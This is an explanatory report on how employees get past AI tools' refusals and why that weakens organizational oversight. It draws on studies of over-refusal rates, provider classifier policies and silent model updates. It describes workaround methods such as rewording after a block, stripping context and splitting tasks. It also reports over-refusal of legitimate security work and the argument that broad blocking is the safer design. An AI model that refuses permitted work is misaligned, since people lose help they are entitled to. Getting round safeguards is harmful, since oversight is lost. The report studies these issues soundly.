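# How employee workarounds to AI refusals weaken organizational oversight

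## What is a refusal workaround, and what does an organization need to see?

A refusal workaround is any step an employee takes, without going through an approved exception route, to avoid an AI tool's refusal or to finish a task after one. Most workarounds are small, such as rephrasing a question, trying another model, or doing the work unaided. They matter for AI governance because a refusal is evidence of how a tool behaves, and when an employee gets past it quickly, nobody else in the company may ever learn that it happened.

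At a hypothetical insurer, 200 fraud and security staff share one approved AI assistant, bought from an outside supplier. Investigators use it to work out how staged-accident rings produce claims that look genuine, and security analysts use it to analyze phishing messages aimed at policyholders. After months of answering, the assistant begins to refuse questions about how fraud schemes work, which are the questions investigators most need to ask. Nobody at the insurer has changed the settings. Within a few days, staff find that rewording a question usually gets an answer, and they carry on with their work.

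This setting is only slightly ahead of current practice. EIOPA, the EU's insurance and pensions authority, surveyed 347 insurers in 25 countries for its *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026) and found that nearly two-thirds already used generative AI, though most were still at the proof-of-concept stage. Most also bought finished products or built on outside models, according to GRC Report's *EIOPA Survey Highlights Rapid but Measured Generative AI Adoption*, so someone other than the insurer usually decides what the model will and will not answer.

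### Refusals, blocks and fallbacks

The EU's AI Act calls the two companies in the example a provider and a deployer. Under the European Commission's *Article 3* text, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional activity. The insurer is a deployer. If it built its own assistant on a purchased model and ran it under its own name, it could also become a provider, but the company that trained the model would still be an outsider.

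A refusal is a response in which an AI system declines all or part of a request. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts responses into full compliance, partial compliance and non-compliance. It classifies them by what they deliver, because models sometimes announce a refusal and then answer anyway, or agree to help and then don't. When a model delivers nothing, the paper also records whether it gives no reason or cites a lack of ability, the provider's rules, or the wrongness of the request. An investigator who reads "I can't help with that" may not know which of these applies.

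An AI system may refuse because it is unable to answer or because a policy prohibits it from answering. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied the first kind of refusal, in which the system either gives no explanation or says it found too little or conflicting information. The 599 participants were less satisfied with these refusals than with false answers, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. People seem to prefer a doubtful answer to none. However, the experiment did not measure what people do after a refusal, and they may react differently to refusals on safety grounds.

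Some refusals are classifier blocks, in which an automated check separate from the model stops the request or the answer, whatever the model would have done. Li and colleagues count these separately. In 2 percent of their cases, an error message indicated that a safety filter had intervened, so there was no reply to analyze. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, a help page from Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes checks that run on every request to its Fable models. They cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memory, so content that the user never typed can trigger a block. At the insurer, a phishing email that an analyst attached for examination could trigger one, even if the analyst's question was harmless.

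After a block, the software may pass the request to another, usually less capable, model to answer. This is called a fallback. In Anthropic's own apps it happens by default. The user sees a notice and a label naming the model that answered, and the conversation stays on that model until the user switches back. Companies that use the models through Anthropic's API have to set up fallback themselves. The response still includes the name of the model that produced it, but whoever built the company's tool decides whether employees see that name.

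A false refusal is a refusal of a request that the provider's own policy would allow. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for developers, benign cybersecurity work can trigger the check meant for cyberattacks, and beneficial life-science work can trigger the one for biology. Other refusals of legitimate work are deliberate. Anthropic describes its blocks on Fable as intentionally broad, and they cover a large share of biology questions that could serve either research or harm. A vaccine researcher with a legitimate purpose can run into such a block because the provider has chosen to stop that kind of question. The two kinds of refusal look the same to the employee. They call for different remedies, since a provider can correct an error but may not want to reverse a decision.

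### Kinds of workaround

The table sorts refusal workarounds by what the employee does. The last column is an inference about what the approved assistant's records could contain afterwards, if the company keeps any.

| Kind | What the employee does | What the assistant's records could hold |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | Asks for the same thing in other words | A refusal, then an answer |
| Leaving out context | Asks again with less information about the task | A refusal, then an answer to a thinner question |
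| Splitting a task | Asks for pieces and assembles them | Several answers, none of them recognizable as the task |
| Switching to another approved model | Takes the request to a second tool the company allows | A refusal here, an answer in another tool's records |
| Using a personal account | Takes the request to a tool the company does not control | A refusal, then silence |
| Doing the work by hand | Finishes without AI | A refusal, then silence |

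The last two rows leave the same trace, although one may have sent claimants' data to an unknown supplier and the other used up an afternoon. Some workarounds also involve no refusal. Staff who have learned which questions the tool refuses stop asking them, or word them cautiously from the start, and the record then looks like that of a tool that never refuses.

Using a personal account to get around a refusal is a form of shadow AI, which *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), following earlier authors, defines as "the unsanctioned use of AI systems outside approved governance frameworks". Shadow AI is the newest form of shadow IT, which is any technology that staff use for work without the IT department's approval. Only some refusal workarounds are shadow AI. Rewording a question inside the approved assistant breaks no rule about which tools to use, so a company could eliminate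 every personal account and still miss this kind of workaround.

Evidence that people take these steps is easy to find but uneven. A Gartner survey of 12,004 employees and managers, reported by Dynamic Business, found that 88 percent of employees with access to their employer's AI tools also used personal ones for work, but that figure counts use for any reason, not only refusals. The evidence on refusals in particular is mostly testimony from security staff. According to InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, some security teams move to open models that they can run locally after yet another refusal by a cloud service. Bianco (2026), in *The safety penalty*, written for the security company Cisco Talos, asserts that every refusal sends the analyst back to manual work. "Every" is surely too strong, since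 analysts have many other ways around a refusal.

Fallback is not strictly a workaround, because no employee does anything. But it has the same effect on the task as switching models by hand, and it takes even less thought.

The steps in the table differ from jailbreaking in the usual malicious sense, where someone manipulates a model into producing what its provider forbids in order to do harm. The insurer's investigators want to catch fraud and assume, often rightly, that their question is allowed. Workarounds also differ from honest clarification, where an employee uses the tool as its makers intended by correcting a misunderstanding or answering the assistant's question.

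The line between clarifying a request and working around a refusal is not sharp. One rough test is whether the second request describes the task more accurately than the first. A clarification does, whereas leaving out context makes the description less accurate, even when the employee's purpose is blameless. A neutral rewording may not change the accuracy at all. The wording alone rarely settles the matter, because an investigator and a fraudster can send the same sentence. Anthropic's guidance lets users whose requests are blocked edit the message and retry, but tells developers that the company charges for certain refused requests to disrupt attempts to circumvent its safeguards at scale. The distinction there seems to depend largely on volume. A reworded question may also comply with the provider's rules but violate the insurer's policy, or the reverse.

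The clearest mark of a workaround is the absence of an approved route. Such routes exist for some kinds of work. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber both give vetted security professionals access with fewer automatic refusals. The insurer's security analysts might qualify, but its fraud investigators probably would not, since insurance fraud is not a cybersecurity specialty. Their only official option is then a feedback button that sends reports to Anthropic and not to their own compliance department.

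A company can also take one of these steps openly. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company, which hosts AI models and datasets, investigated an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent in July 2026. Its staff first used commercial models to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which were full of real attack commands. The team moved the work to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model running on its own machines, then published what had happened and passed the feedback to the providers. The team had switched models after a refusal, but everyone with a reason to know about the refusals found out, and the company drew a lesson about preparing a backup model before the next incident. At the imaginary insurer, the same kind of step leaves no such record.

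### Who is supposed to know

Organizational oversight is the work of those formally responsible for knowing how an AI tool behaves and how staff use it. Companies assign this work to different departments. *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (Sentinella, Fuelle et al., 2025) drew on a spring 2024 survey of more than 670 people and found that primary responsibility for AI governance sat with privacy teams in 22 percent of cases, legal and compliance in 22 percent, IT in 17 percent and security in 5 percent. According to MUFG's (2026) summary, a later McKinsey and Stanford survey of nearly 500 respondents, which appears in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, found that the work falls mainly to technology, information security and compliance functions. The two surveys do not establish a trend, since the first came from the IAPP, a professional body with roots in privacy, and its respondents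 may well be weighted toward that field. The IAPP, writing about the same index, also describes responsibility moving from data and analytics teams to dedicated AI governance roles.

European insurers have more detailed guidance. EIOPA (2025) addressed an opinion on AI governance to national supervisors in August 2025. It creates no new rules, but DLA Piper's *EIOPA publishes opinion on AI governance and risk management* (2025) interprets it to mean that insurers stay responsible for AI systems that third parties developed, and that they should define roles, set up escalation procedures and maintain human oversight for as long as a system is in use. AAE (2025), the association of Europe's actuaries, says that the governing body is accountable and that compliance, audit, the data protection officer and the actuarial function take part, possibly with an AI officer or committee.

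These people need to know that a refusal happened, why, and whether the pattern of refusals has changed, which doesn't require reading every conversation.

Detecting a refusal is harder than it sounds. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* warns developers that a classifier refusal from Claude reaches an organization's software as a successful response, so monitoring that watches only for errors will miss it. When the model itself refuses, the refusal arrives as ordinary text, and a program has to read the text to recognize it. This difference is not quite settled, however, because a June 2026 Anthropic billing guide describes both kinds of refusal as arriving with the same refusal marker. Partial answers are even harder to detect.

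A classifier block usually comes with a category, such as cyber or biology, that indicates the reason. Insurance fraud fits none of the specific categories, so a block on the investigators' questions would presumably fall under the catch-all category of general harms or have no category. The insurer's compliance staff would learn little from that. They would still have to find out whether the provider had tightened a check, someone in IT had changed the assistant's standing instructions, or investigators had started attaching a new type of file.

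A single refusal can't show whether the pattern of refusals has changed. Security professionals quoted by InternetUA complain that the same request gets a full answer one day and a cautious, shortened answer or a flat refusal on another. With answers that inconsistent, only the refusal rate over time would distinguish a temporary run of refusals from a new policy. Bianco accordingly advises organizations to monitor their refusal rates. He wants to keep security teams working, but the same figures would also be useful for oversight.

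Each of the insurer's team leaders knows that the assistant has become more reluctant to help with fraud and that requests now have to be worded differently, but this doesn't give the insurer everything it needs to see. A handful of refusals a week looks like a quirk to someone who sees one team, and only someone who compares the teams can see that the refusals all began in the same week. Team leaders also have no standing to question the provider or to decide whether a substitute model is good enough for fraud work. Because they are judged on closed cases, they consider the problem solved once a workaround gets cases closed. Schellman's *New Report* (2026), on a survey by an auditing firm, says organizations as a whole tend to do much the same when something goes wrong with AI, correcting the immediate issue without examining why their governance let it happen. Local knowledge becomes organizational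 oversight when it reaches someone with the duty and the authority to act on it, in a form that remains available after the team leader has left the job.

When investigators work around refusals, the insurer may miss a pattern indicating that the assistant no longer behaves as it did when the insurer approved it. If the refusals were false, each workaround may still have been right, since the investigators were entitled to the answers and the insurer caught its fraudsters. But a model that has changed in how it handles fraud questions may have changed in other ways too, some of which don't produce refusals.

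The claim that workarounds weaken oversight is a hypothesis with two parts. The first is that workarounds hide changes in a model's behavior from the people responsible for overseeing it, and the second is that better records would reveal those changes. No known study measures the whole process from refusal to lost oversight, so the case rests on evidence about separate steps. Either part could be wrong without the other. If staff complain to the help desk while they reword their questions, compliance can still learn of the change, and the first part is wrong for that company. If staff have already stopped asking the questions that the model refuses, a better log of refusals would not help because there are no refusals left to record.

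## Why do AI systems refuse legitimate work, and how often?

Every refusal that an employee works around starts with a provider's decision about what its system should decline. The number of refusals an employee sees depends heavily on the job. Someone who drafts letters to policyholders may never get one, while a malware analyst may get them every day.

### How refusals arise

Part of a model's tendency to refuse comes from its training. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers usually write a detailed policy, collect or generate examples that follow from it, and train the model to refuse the prohibited requests. The model learns from examples rather than looking up rules, so small differences in a request can change the result. In one of the paper's examples, three leading models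 refused one request but complied with another that asked for identical actions and differed only in its opening text. Linder and colleagues argue that refusals should depend on the technical content of a request, since anyone can lie about their purpose.

Other refusals come from classifiers, which are usually smaller AI systems. DeepLearning.AI's article *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes a two-stage check in Claude Opus 5. A probe reads the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a request, and passes anything suspicious to a second model that judges the text. Classifiers also learn from examples. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewrote its rules about which biology questions to allow, built new training data from those rules and retrained the classifier. A tool's refusals can therefore change even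 when the provider hasn't retrained the main model.

### Why a provider accepts false refusals

No classifier separates dangerous requests from harmless ones perfectly, so the provider has to choose which mistake to make more often. Suppose that answering one dangerous request does 10,000 times as much damage as blocking one harmless request. Blocking then does less expected damage whenever the chance of danger is above roughly 1 in 10,000, so the provider should block requests just above that threshold even though nearly all of them are harmless.

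Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) makes a similar argument without the numbers. The company deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin, and it made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin also limits the damage when someone tricks a classifier. Many such tricks get only slightly past the boundary, so when the margin is large, they give access only to material that was probably harmless anyway.

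In biology, even a perfect reading of a request might not show whether it is legitimate, because a request from a drug company can look the same as one from someone building a weapon. Anthropic points out that making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and that the blood pressure drug captopril came from research that isolated toxic components of snake venom. In its own assessments, the company found that Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant help that was unavailable elsewhere. In cybersecurity, Linder and colleagues say, a small fraction of attacks causes a disproportionate share of the harm, while the benefit to defenders accumulates over many ordinary requests. Failing to refuse one malicious request could therefore do far more harm than the average per request would suggest.

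Anthropic's alternative was to hold Fable 5 back for weeks or months while it refined the classifiers. Broad blocking let programmers and office workers use the model in the meantime. Most people whose requests were blocked still got an answer from a weaker model, which makes each mistaken block less harmful and so justifies a wider safety margin. The strict blocking also provided some real protection. In tests that Anthropic published at the launch, the classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of offensive hacking tasks, though nobody in those tests was trying to evade the classifiers. A separate bug bounty found no universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behavior, in more than 1,000 hours, though the UK's AI Security Institute made progress toward one during a brief initial test.

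This is a strong case for blocking help that an attacker can't get elsewhere. It is weaker for routine work, because attackers can use models without safeguards while defenders in companies mostly can't. Anthropic partly accepts this point in a later post about its cyber safeguards. The company classifies finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find as low-risk, but says it still blocks a large fraction of requests in that category.

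The calculation also depends on how much harm a false refusal does, and the provider sees only part of that harm, such as customers leaving. Joseph Perla, the founder of a routing company, told reporters that his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of its interventions, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). But if an analyst at the insurer moves a blocked task to a personal account, the insurer bears the risk and Anthropic has no way to measure it.

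### The Scale AI study

Researchers at Scale AI, an AI data and evaluation company, measured how often models refuse plainly legitimate work. In *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, March 2026), they analyzed 2,390 requests for help, each with a single reply, from students in the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The models refused 291 of the requests, or 12.2 percent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5 percent, OpenAI's GPT-4o 10.2 percent and Meta's Llama-3.3-70B 6.6 percent.

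The researchers defined refusal broadly. Their software searched the replies for typical phrases and counted outright refusals, deflections such as advice to consult a professional, and generic guidance that lacked usable detail.

| Requests | Share refused |
|---|---|
| All requests | 12.2% |
| With security terms such as "exploit" or "payload" | 30.5% |
| Without such terms | 11.2% |
| With a statement of authorization | 21.8% |
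| Without one | 11.6% |
| System hardening | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

The figure for system hardening is surprising because hardening, which means changing a system to make it more difficult to attack, is about as defensive as security work gets. Vocabulary explains part of the pattern, but apparently not most of it. When Campbell and colleagues tried to predict refusals from security terms and statements of authorization alone, they scored 0.572, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Using a numerical representation of each request's overall meaning raised the score to 0.827. The models seem to have refused requests that resembled attacks in meaning, as a defender's questions about an attack naturally do.

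The most important finding for workarounds is that students who said they were on the defending team, or that the competition was sanctioned, were refused more often. When the researchers removed these statements from requests, the refusal rate on the same tasks fell from 21.8 to 13.7 percent. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to associate claims of authorization with attempts to trick them. Some of the drop may be due to chance, since a model that refuses a request may answer it when asked again in the same words. If the pattern holds in workplaces, though, employees who explain a task honestly will be refused more often than those who say less, and staff will learn to leave context out.

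Several of these comparisons rest on small groups. Going by the reported percentages, only about 120 of the 2,390 requests contained security terms, and fewer than 150 mentioned authorization. The study's highest refusal rate, 50 percent for requests with both, seems to come from about ten requests. Students who used words like "exploit" may also have been asking for riskier things, so the words themselves may not have caused the refusals.

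The 12.2 percent figure is better understood as the share of requests on which the models failed to help legitimate users, whether by mistake or by design. It is not quite a rate of false refusals, because although the students all had a good reason to ask, a provider's policy may prohibit some kinds of help even to people with good reasons. All three models date from 2024, so the insurer also can't use the figure to predict how its assistant will behave today.

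### Claude Fable 5 since June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with classifiers that covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's outputs to train another). Anthropic reported that the classifiers triggered in less than 5 percent of sessions on average.

Outside testers found higher rates. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, another DeepLearning.AI article, collected their results from June. Artificial Analysis recorded fallbacks on about 8 percent of the tasks in its main index. Fable 5 refused about 35 percent of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, which tests models on long tasks they carry out largely by themselves. Vals AI reported that the model refused nearly all questions about biology and cybersecurity. Its score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93 to 56 percent when Vals AI counted refusals as failures instead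 of letting the weaker model answer.

These results are consistent with Anthropic's figure, because benchmarks contain far more science and security questions than ordinary use does, and an average over all sessions can hide a high rate in one profession. For example, 8 percent of sessions might involve security or biology, including those of the insurer's security analysts. If the classifiers intervened in half of the security and biology sessions but only 1 percent of the others, the overall average would still be just under 5 percent.

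The rates have also changed several times since the launch. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 in June because of US export controls and restored it on July 1 with a new cybersecurity classifier. The company acknowledged in its announcement that the classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. In August it narrowed the biology classifier, which had blocked almost all biology questions, and measured about 85 percent fewer biology-related fallbacks in testing. Questions about symptoms, lab results and textbook biology now mostly get through.

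Two new versions reduced the blocks further. Axios reported that some users could expect roughly 60 percent fewer cybersecurity interventions per session with Fable 5.1, released in September. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2, which followed in November, blocked about 55 percent fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's early testing, with a drop of about 60 percent in cybersecurity and 40 percent in biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, which, if true, means that about half of the blocks on Fable 5.1 added no protection.

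Anthropic's figures, however, count all blocks without separating false refusals from intended ones. The company has said only that, as of September 2026, its false-positive rates were lowest for biology, distillation and the development of advanced language models, which its classifiers now also cover. Cybersecurity is missing from that list, so its rate is presumably higher.

Several kinds of work still set off the classifiers on Fable 5.2. Requests for working exploits or penetration testing (authorized attacks on a system to find its weaknesses) go to the older Opus 4.8. Most biology research, including virology, toxicology and drug design, and a narrow set of tasks in building advanced language models go to Opus 5. Attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning get no answer from any model. Anthropic tells security users to expect frequent fallbacks to another model and recommends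 against using Fable for professional biology research.

To judge whether a particular block is a false refusal, an organization can compare it with the list of cybersecurity uses that Anthropic published after the relaunch. The list has four classes:

- **Prohibited use**, such as developing ransomware, which the classifiers should always block.
- **High-risk dual use**, such as penetration testing and writing exploits, which Anthropic blocks until it can better control who has access.
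- **Low-risk dual use**, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, where it expects to allow many requests but still blocks a large fraction.
- **Benign use**, such as debugging, log analysis, incident response and taking malware apart to see how it works, which it doesn't intend to block.

By this list, blocking an analyst who is examining malware would be a mistake, whereas blocking a penetration tester would be intentional. The list also places fraud and scams outside the scope of the cybersecurity classifiers, although other classifiers may cover them. The refusals that the insurer's fraud investigators meet would therefore have to come from another classifier or from the model's training, and improving the cybersecurity filter might not help them.

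The employee often can't make this comparison, because it requires knowing what caused the block. The classifiers also read files and search results, so an analyst might reword her question three times when the trigger was a paragraph in an attached incident report. If she then removes the attachment for some other reason and gets an answer, she may conclude that her last rewording worked. Switching back to Fable can also fail, because the original material is still in the conversation and triggers the check again.

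OpenAI's systems work in a broadly similar way. OpenAI distinguishes system-level safety messages, which can block, slow or reroute a request, from refusals, in which the model replies but declines to help. Its help pages give no refusal rates for current models. In the Scale AI study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused almost twice as often as GPT-4o, but both models date from 2024.

### Verified access for professionals

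When a provider can't tell from a request whether the person asking is a defender or an attacker, it can try to find out who the person is. Anthropic and OpenAI do this through their programs for vetted security professionals. The table is based on Anthropic's help page *Cyber Verification Program* and OpenAI's description of Daybreak, the current name for the levels of its Trusted Access for Cyber program.

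| Program and level | Main work covered | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Organizations and individuals |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Authorized penetration testing, writing exploits | Organizations |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Testing critical systems such as power grids | Organizations |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Code review, malware analysis, incident response | Organizations and individuals |
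| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Advanced security assessments, vulnerability research | Organizations |

An individual applying for Defense Access must show a government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. According to Anthropic, an outside contractor, Persona, collects and holds both. An organization must also supply its registration details, describe its security work and confirm that it has certain account protections. Everyone enrolled must normally let Anthropic retain their data to look for misuse. Red Team Access also requires background checks and company-controlled devices, among other things, and has a default limit of 75 users. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and on Red Team Access in two weeks, though Red Team reviews are taking longer because of demand.

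OpenAI asks individuals for a paid plan, identity verification and a physical security key, and it doesn't offer the program in every region. Organizations go through a separate review.

An October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page listed reasons for turning an organization down, including work that isn't defensive, an identity Anthropic can't confirm, and the risk that a government could compel access. The company is also more cautious with organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

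Approved users can still get refusals. On Anthropic's enterprise plans, an administrator has to assign the access to particular roles, and in OpenAI's Codex app, the user has to turn on a setting that is off by default. An access level also may not cover every model. Daybreak Blue, for example, leaves the standard safeguards in place on GPT-6.2 Astra. Both companies warn that their safeguards may still block permitted work. For an approved employee who gets a refusal, rewording the question is probably quicker than checking any of these causes.

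Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* points life sciences organizations to a verification program for their internal research, separate from the one for cybersecurity. The cybersecurity program leaves the biology safeguards in place, so a company that does both may need to apply twice.

Some professionals don't apply for verification at all. In ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a product engineer describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to look for easy security improvements in a product they worked on. Claude Code found a flaw that needed a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. The engineer knew about the verification program but objected to the wait, the loss of any exemption from data retention, the ID requirement and the possibility of being rejected anyway. The engineer switched to GLM 5.3, an open-weight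 model hosted in the EU, which confirmed the flaw, helped fix it and checked the fix.

Two of these objections are weaker under the program's current terms. The target for Defense Access is now two days, and organizations that already have a retention exemption for Fable or Mythos models can keep that exemption for internal use. The objections to showing an ID and to the uncertain outcome remain. It is also unclear how much of the refused work Anthropic meant to allow. Anthropic lists fixing a simple flaw as benign, but demonstrating that an attacker could exploit the flaw comes close to work that it deliberately blocks.

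One angry blog post isn't enough to estimate how many professionals decline to apply. In a related case, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have kept the private questions for 30 days. An insurer that handles claimants' medical and financial records could also object to data retention, and its analysts would then face the standard safeguards even if their work was legitimate.

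## How can a model's behavior change without its users being told?

The insurer's assistant began refusing questions about fraud even though nobody at the insurer had changed its settings. The insurer controls little of what produces an answer. The developer that trained the model, the company that runs it and the supplier that built the assistant can each make changes that affect its answers, and the investigators may not be told.

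*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as a change that makes a real difference to what users get from an AI system already in service, without a public notice tying the change to a named version and a date. Quietly adjusting a filter can therefore be a silent update, while replacing an entire model with such a notice is not. An entry in a changelog, the provider's dated list of changes, is enough notice even if no customer reads it.

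### What a provider can change

Abraham and Bucknall sort changes by where they happen. At the model layer, a provider changes the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. It can train the model further or quantize it, which means storing the weights less precisely so the model costs less to run. In July 2026, for example, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a version of its V4-Flash model with the same architecture and size as before. According to the company's *Change Log*, DeepSeek had redone only the later stage of training.

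The system layer is everything the provider puts around the model. It includes the system prompt (standing instructions that the model reads before each request), classifiers, the tools and documents available to the model, and the rules that decide which model handles a request. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards, according to the *System Card* (2026), the safety document released with them. On a programming test, Mythos 5 scored 88 percent and Fable 5 scored 84.3 percent, because Fable 5's safeguards sent about a fifth of the attempts to a weaker model.

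The system layer also includes the limit on how much computation a model may use for an answer. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained a small open-weight model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. When the model reasoned step by step before answering, it did as well on alignment tests as a version trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of its training advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off and the weights unchanged, its behavior grew steadily worse as the harmful share increased. A provider that shortens a model's reasoning to save money could therefore expose behavior that earlier tests had missed. However, Kaplan created the problem deliberately and did not study any provider's update.

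Behavior can also differ between the products through which people reach a model. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 56 conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-5, half in the ChatGPT interface and half through the API. Another AI model played a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. According to OpenAI's documentation, the API versions existed so that people could evaluate the chatbot's behavior. Yet GPT-4o referred the user to outside help 40 times as often in the chatbot as through the API. If the insurer's assistant uses the API, a compliance officer who tries a fraud question in the public chatbot may learn little about what the investigators see.

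### One name, many models

A company's software requests a model by name. Some names refer to a snapshot, which is one fixed version. Others are aliases, which stay the same but can be pointed by the provider at newer versions. An alias keeps the software working when the provider retires an old version, and it lets the company get improvements without rewriting code. It also means the model can change without the company doing anything.

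DeepSeek used the alias deepseek-chat for ten successive releases over nineteen months, from a version of V2 in May 2024 to V3.2 in December 2025. The model behind the alias changed on September 22, 2025, and again on September 29. If a company had approved deepseek-chat on September 20, its approval would have been two versions out of date by the end of the month. In April 2026 DeepSeek pointed the alias at V4-Flash and announced that it would retire the name in July.

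DeepSeek listed each of these updates with a version and a date. But the entries are about things like coding scores, translation quality and a tendency to mix Chinese with English, and none of the ten mentions refusals. Someone who read every entry would have known that the model had changed but not whether it would still answer a question about staged accidents.

DeepSeek did make one of the changes easy to examine. After V3.2-Exp replaced V3.1-Terminus, the company kept the older model running at a temporary address until October 15, 2025, which gave customers 16 days to compare the two. According to DeepSeek's *V3.1-Terminus Comparison Testing*, a request for deepseek-chat at that address returned the exact version name.

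A version number in a name doesn't guarantee a fixed model. DeepSeek put its retrained model behind the existing name deepseek-v4-flash in July 2026, and in September it temporarily routed that name to V4.1 Flash. By contrast, Abraham and Bucknall report that since the Claude 4.6 generation, some of Anthropic's model names identify fixed snapshots even though they carry no date. Customers have to read each provider's documentation to find out which kind of name they are using.

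Even a true snapshot fixes only the model, and the provider can still change the classifiers in front of it, as Anthropic did when it narrowed Fable 5's biology filter in August. An insurer that had pinned its model could see refusals jump while the model name in its records stayed the same.

### What providers disclose

To find out how much outsiders can learn about such changes, Abraham and Bucknall scored nine companies that offer their own models through an API: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. They also scored seven hosts, which run models for customers and often serve several developers' models.

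The scorecard has 29 questions for providers, worth a maximum of 37 points, on topics such as version names, changelogs, the retirement of old models and safety evaluations. Most yes-or-no questions are worth one point, while questions with numerical answers, such as how many days' notice a provider gives before retiring a model, are worth up to three. One rater scored every company using public documents and ordinary API access, and a co-author checked whether the evidence supported the scores. When all nine providers scored zero on a question, the researchers searched specifically for counterexamples.

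The average was 16.4 points. OpenAI scored highest with 23 and Meta lowest with 8. The individual answers are more informative than the totals.

| What an outsider can find | Providers |
|---|---|
| Model names with a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| A changelog or release notes | 8 of 9 |
| Numerical results from safety tests | 7 of 9 |
| Documentation of a snapshot that customers can pin | 5 of 9 |
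| A list of which snapshot each alias points to | 2 of 9 |
| Safety-relevant changes marked in the changelog | 2 of 9 |
| A safety evaluation that names a fixed snapshot | 1 of 9 |
| The snapshot behind the provider's chatbot | 0 of 7 |
| A way to match a served model to its safety evaluation | 0 of 9 |

The scorecard's row on safety-relevant changes is the most relevant to the insurer because it includes changes to refusal behavior and safety filters. Only two of the nine providers flagged such changes. Most providers reliably announced new models and prices, but fewer than half documented changes in the behavior of existing models at all.

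Seven of the providers publish numerical results from safety tests, so the last row doesn't mean that they neglect testing. It is hard to connect those results to the model that answers a customer's request. OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5, for example, reports results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but the API offers dated snapshots such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, and the document doesn't specify which snapshot the company tested. Anthropic came closest by naming a fixed snapshot, although some of its results on dangerous capabilities are the highest scores from several internal versions. Even with a named snapshot, a customer has to trust that the name in an API response is accurate and that the classifiers and system prompt match those used in the tests.

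Contracts can make independent checks even harder. Six of the nine providers have terms that forbid benchmarking or restrict competitive use in ways that could discourage it. Cohere's terms explicitly prohibit benchmarking, even though it came second on the scorecard with 22 points.

Abraham and Bucknall caution that a low score is evidence of missing public information, not of misconduct. A zero in the last row doesn't show that anyone swapped a model after testing it. A large customer may also learn things under its contract that the scorecard couldn't count. But the insurer bought its assistant from a supplier, so it would receive even a notice the provider sent to its developers only if the supplier passed it on.

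A model's behavior can also depend on which company hosts it. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own API doesn't have, so the same GPT-5 model can respond differently on the two services. If the insurer's supplier moved the assistant from one to the other, refusals could change even if the model didn't. Hosts may also quantize models differently, and only one of the seven, Together AI, disclosed the precision it used for each model. Hosts also retire models on different dates. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API in April 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until September, 143 days later.

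### Shifts in refusals that nobody announced

Missing disclosures would matter less if models behaved consistently between announcements. To check whether they do, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) built a system called AI Watchman, described in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*. Every two weeks in the summer of 2025, the system prompted OpenAI's GPT models and DeepSeek's model to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages, covering 421 topics of public debate, and recorded which pages each model declined to repeat. The pages stayed the same, so any change in the results had to come from the models or from chance.

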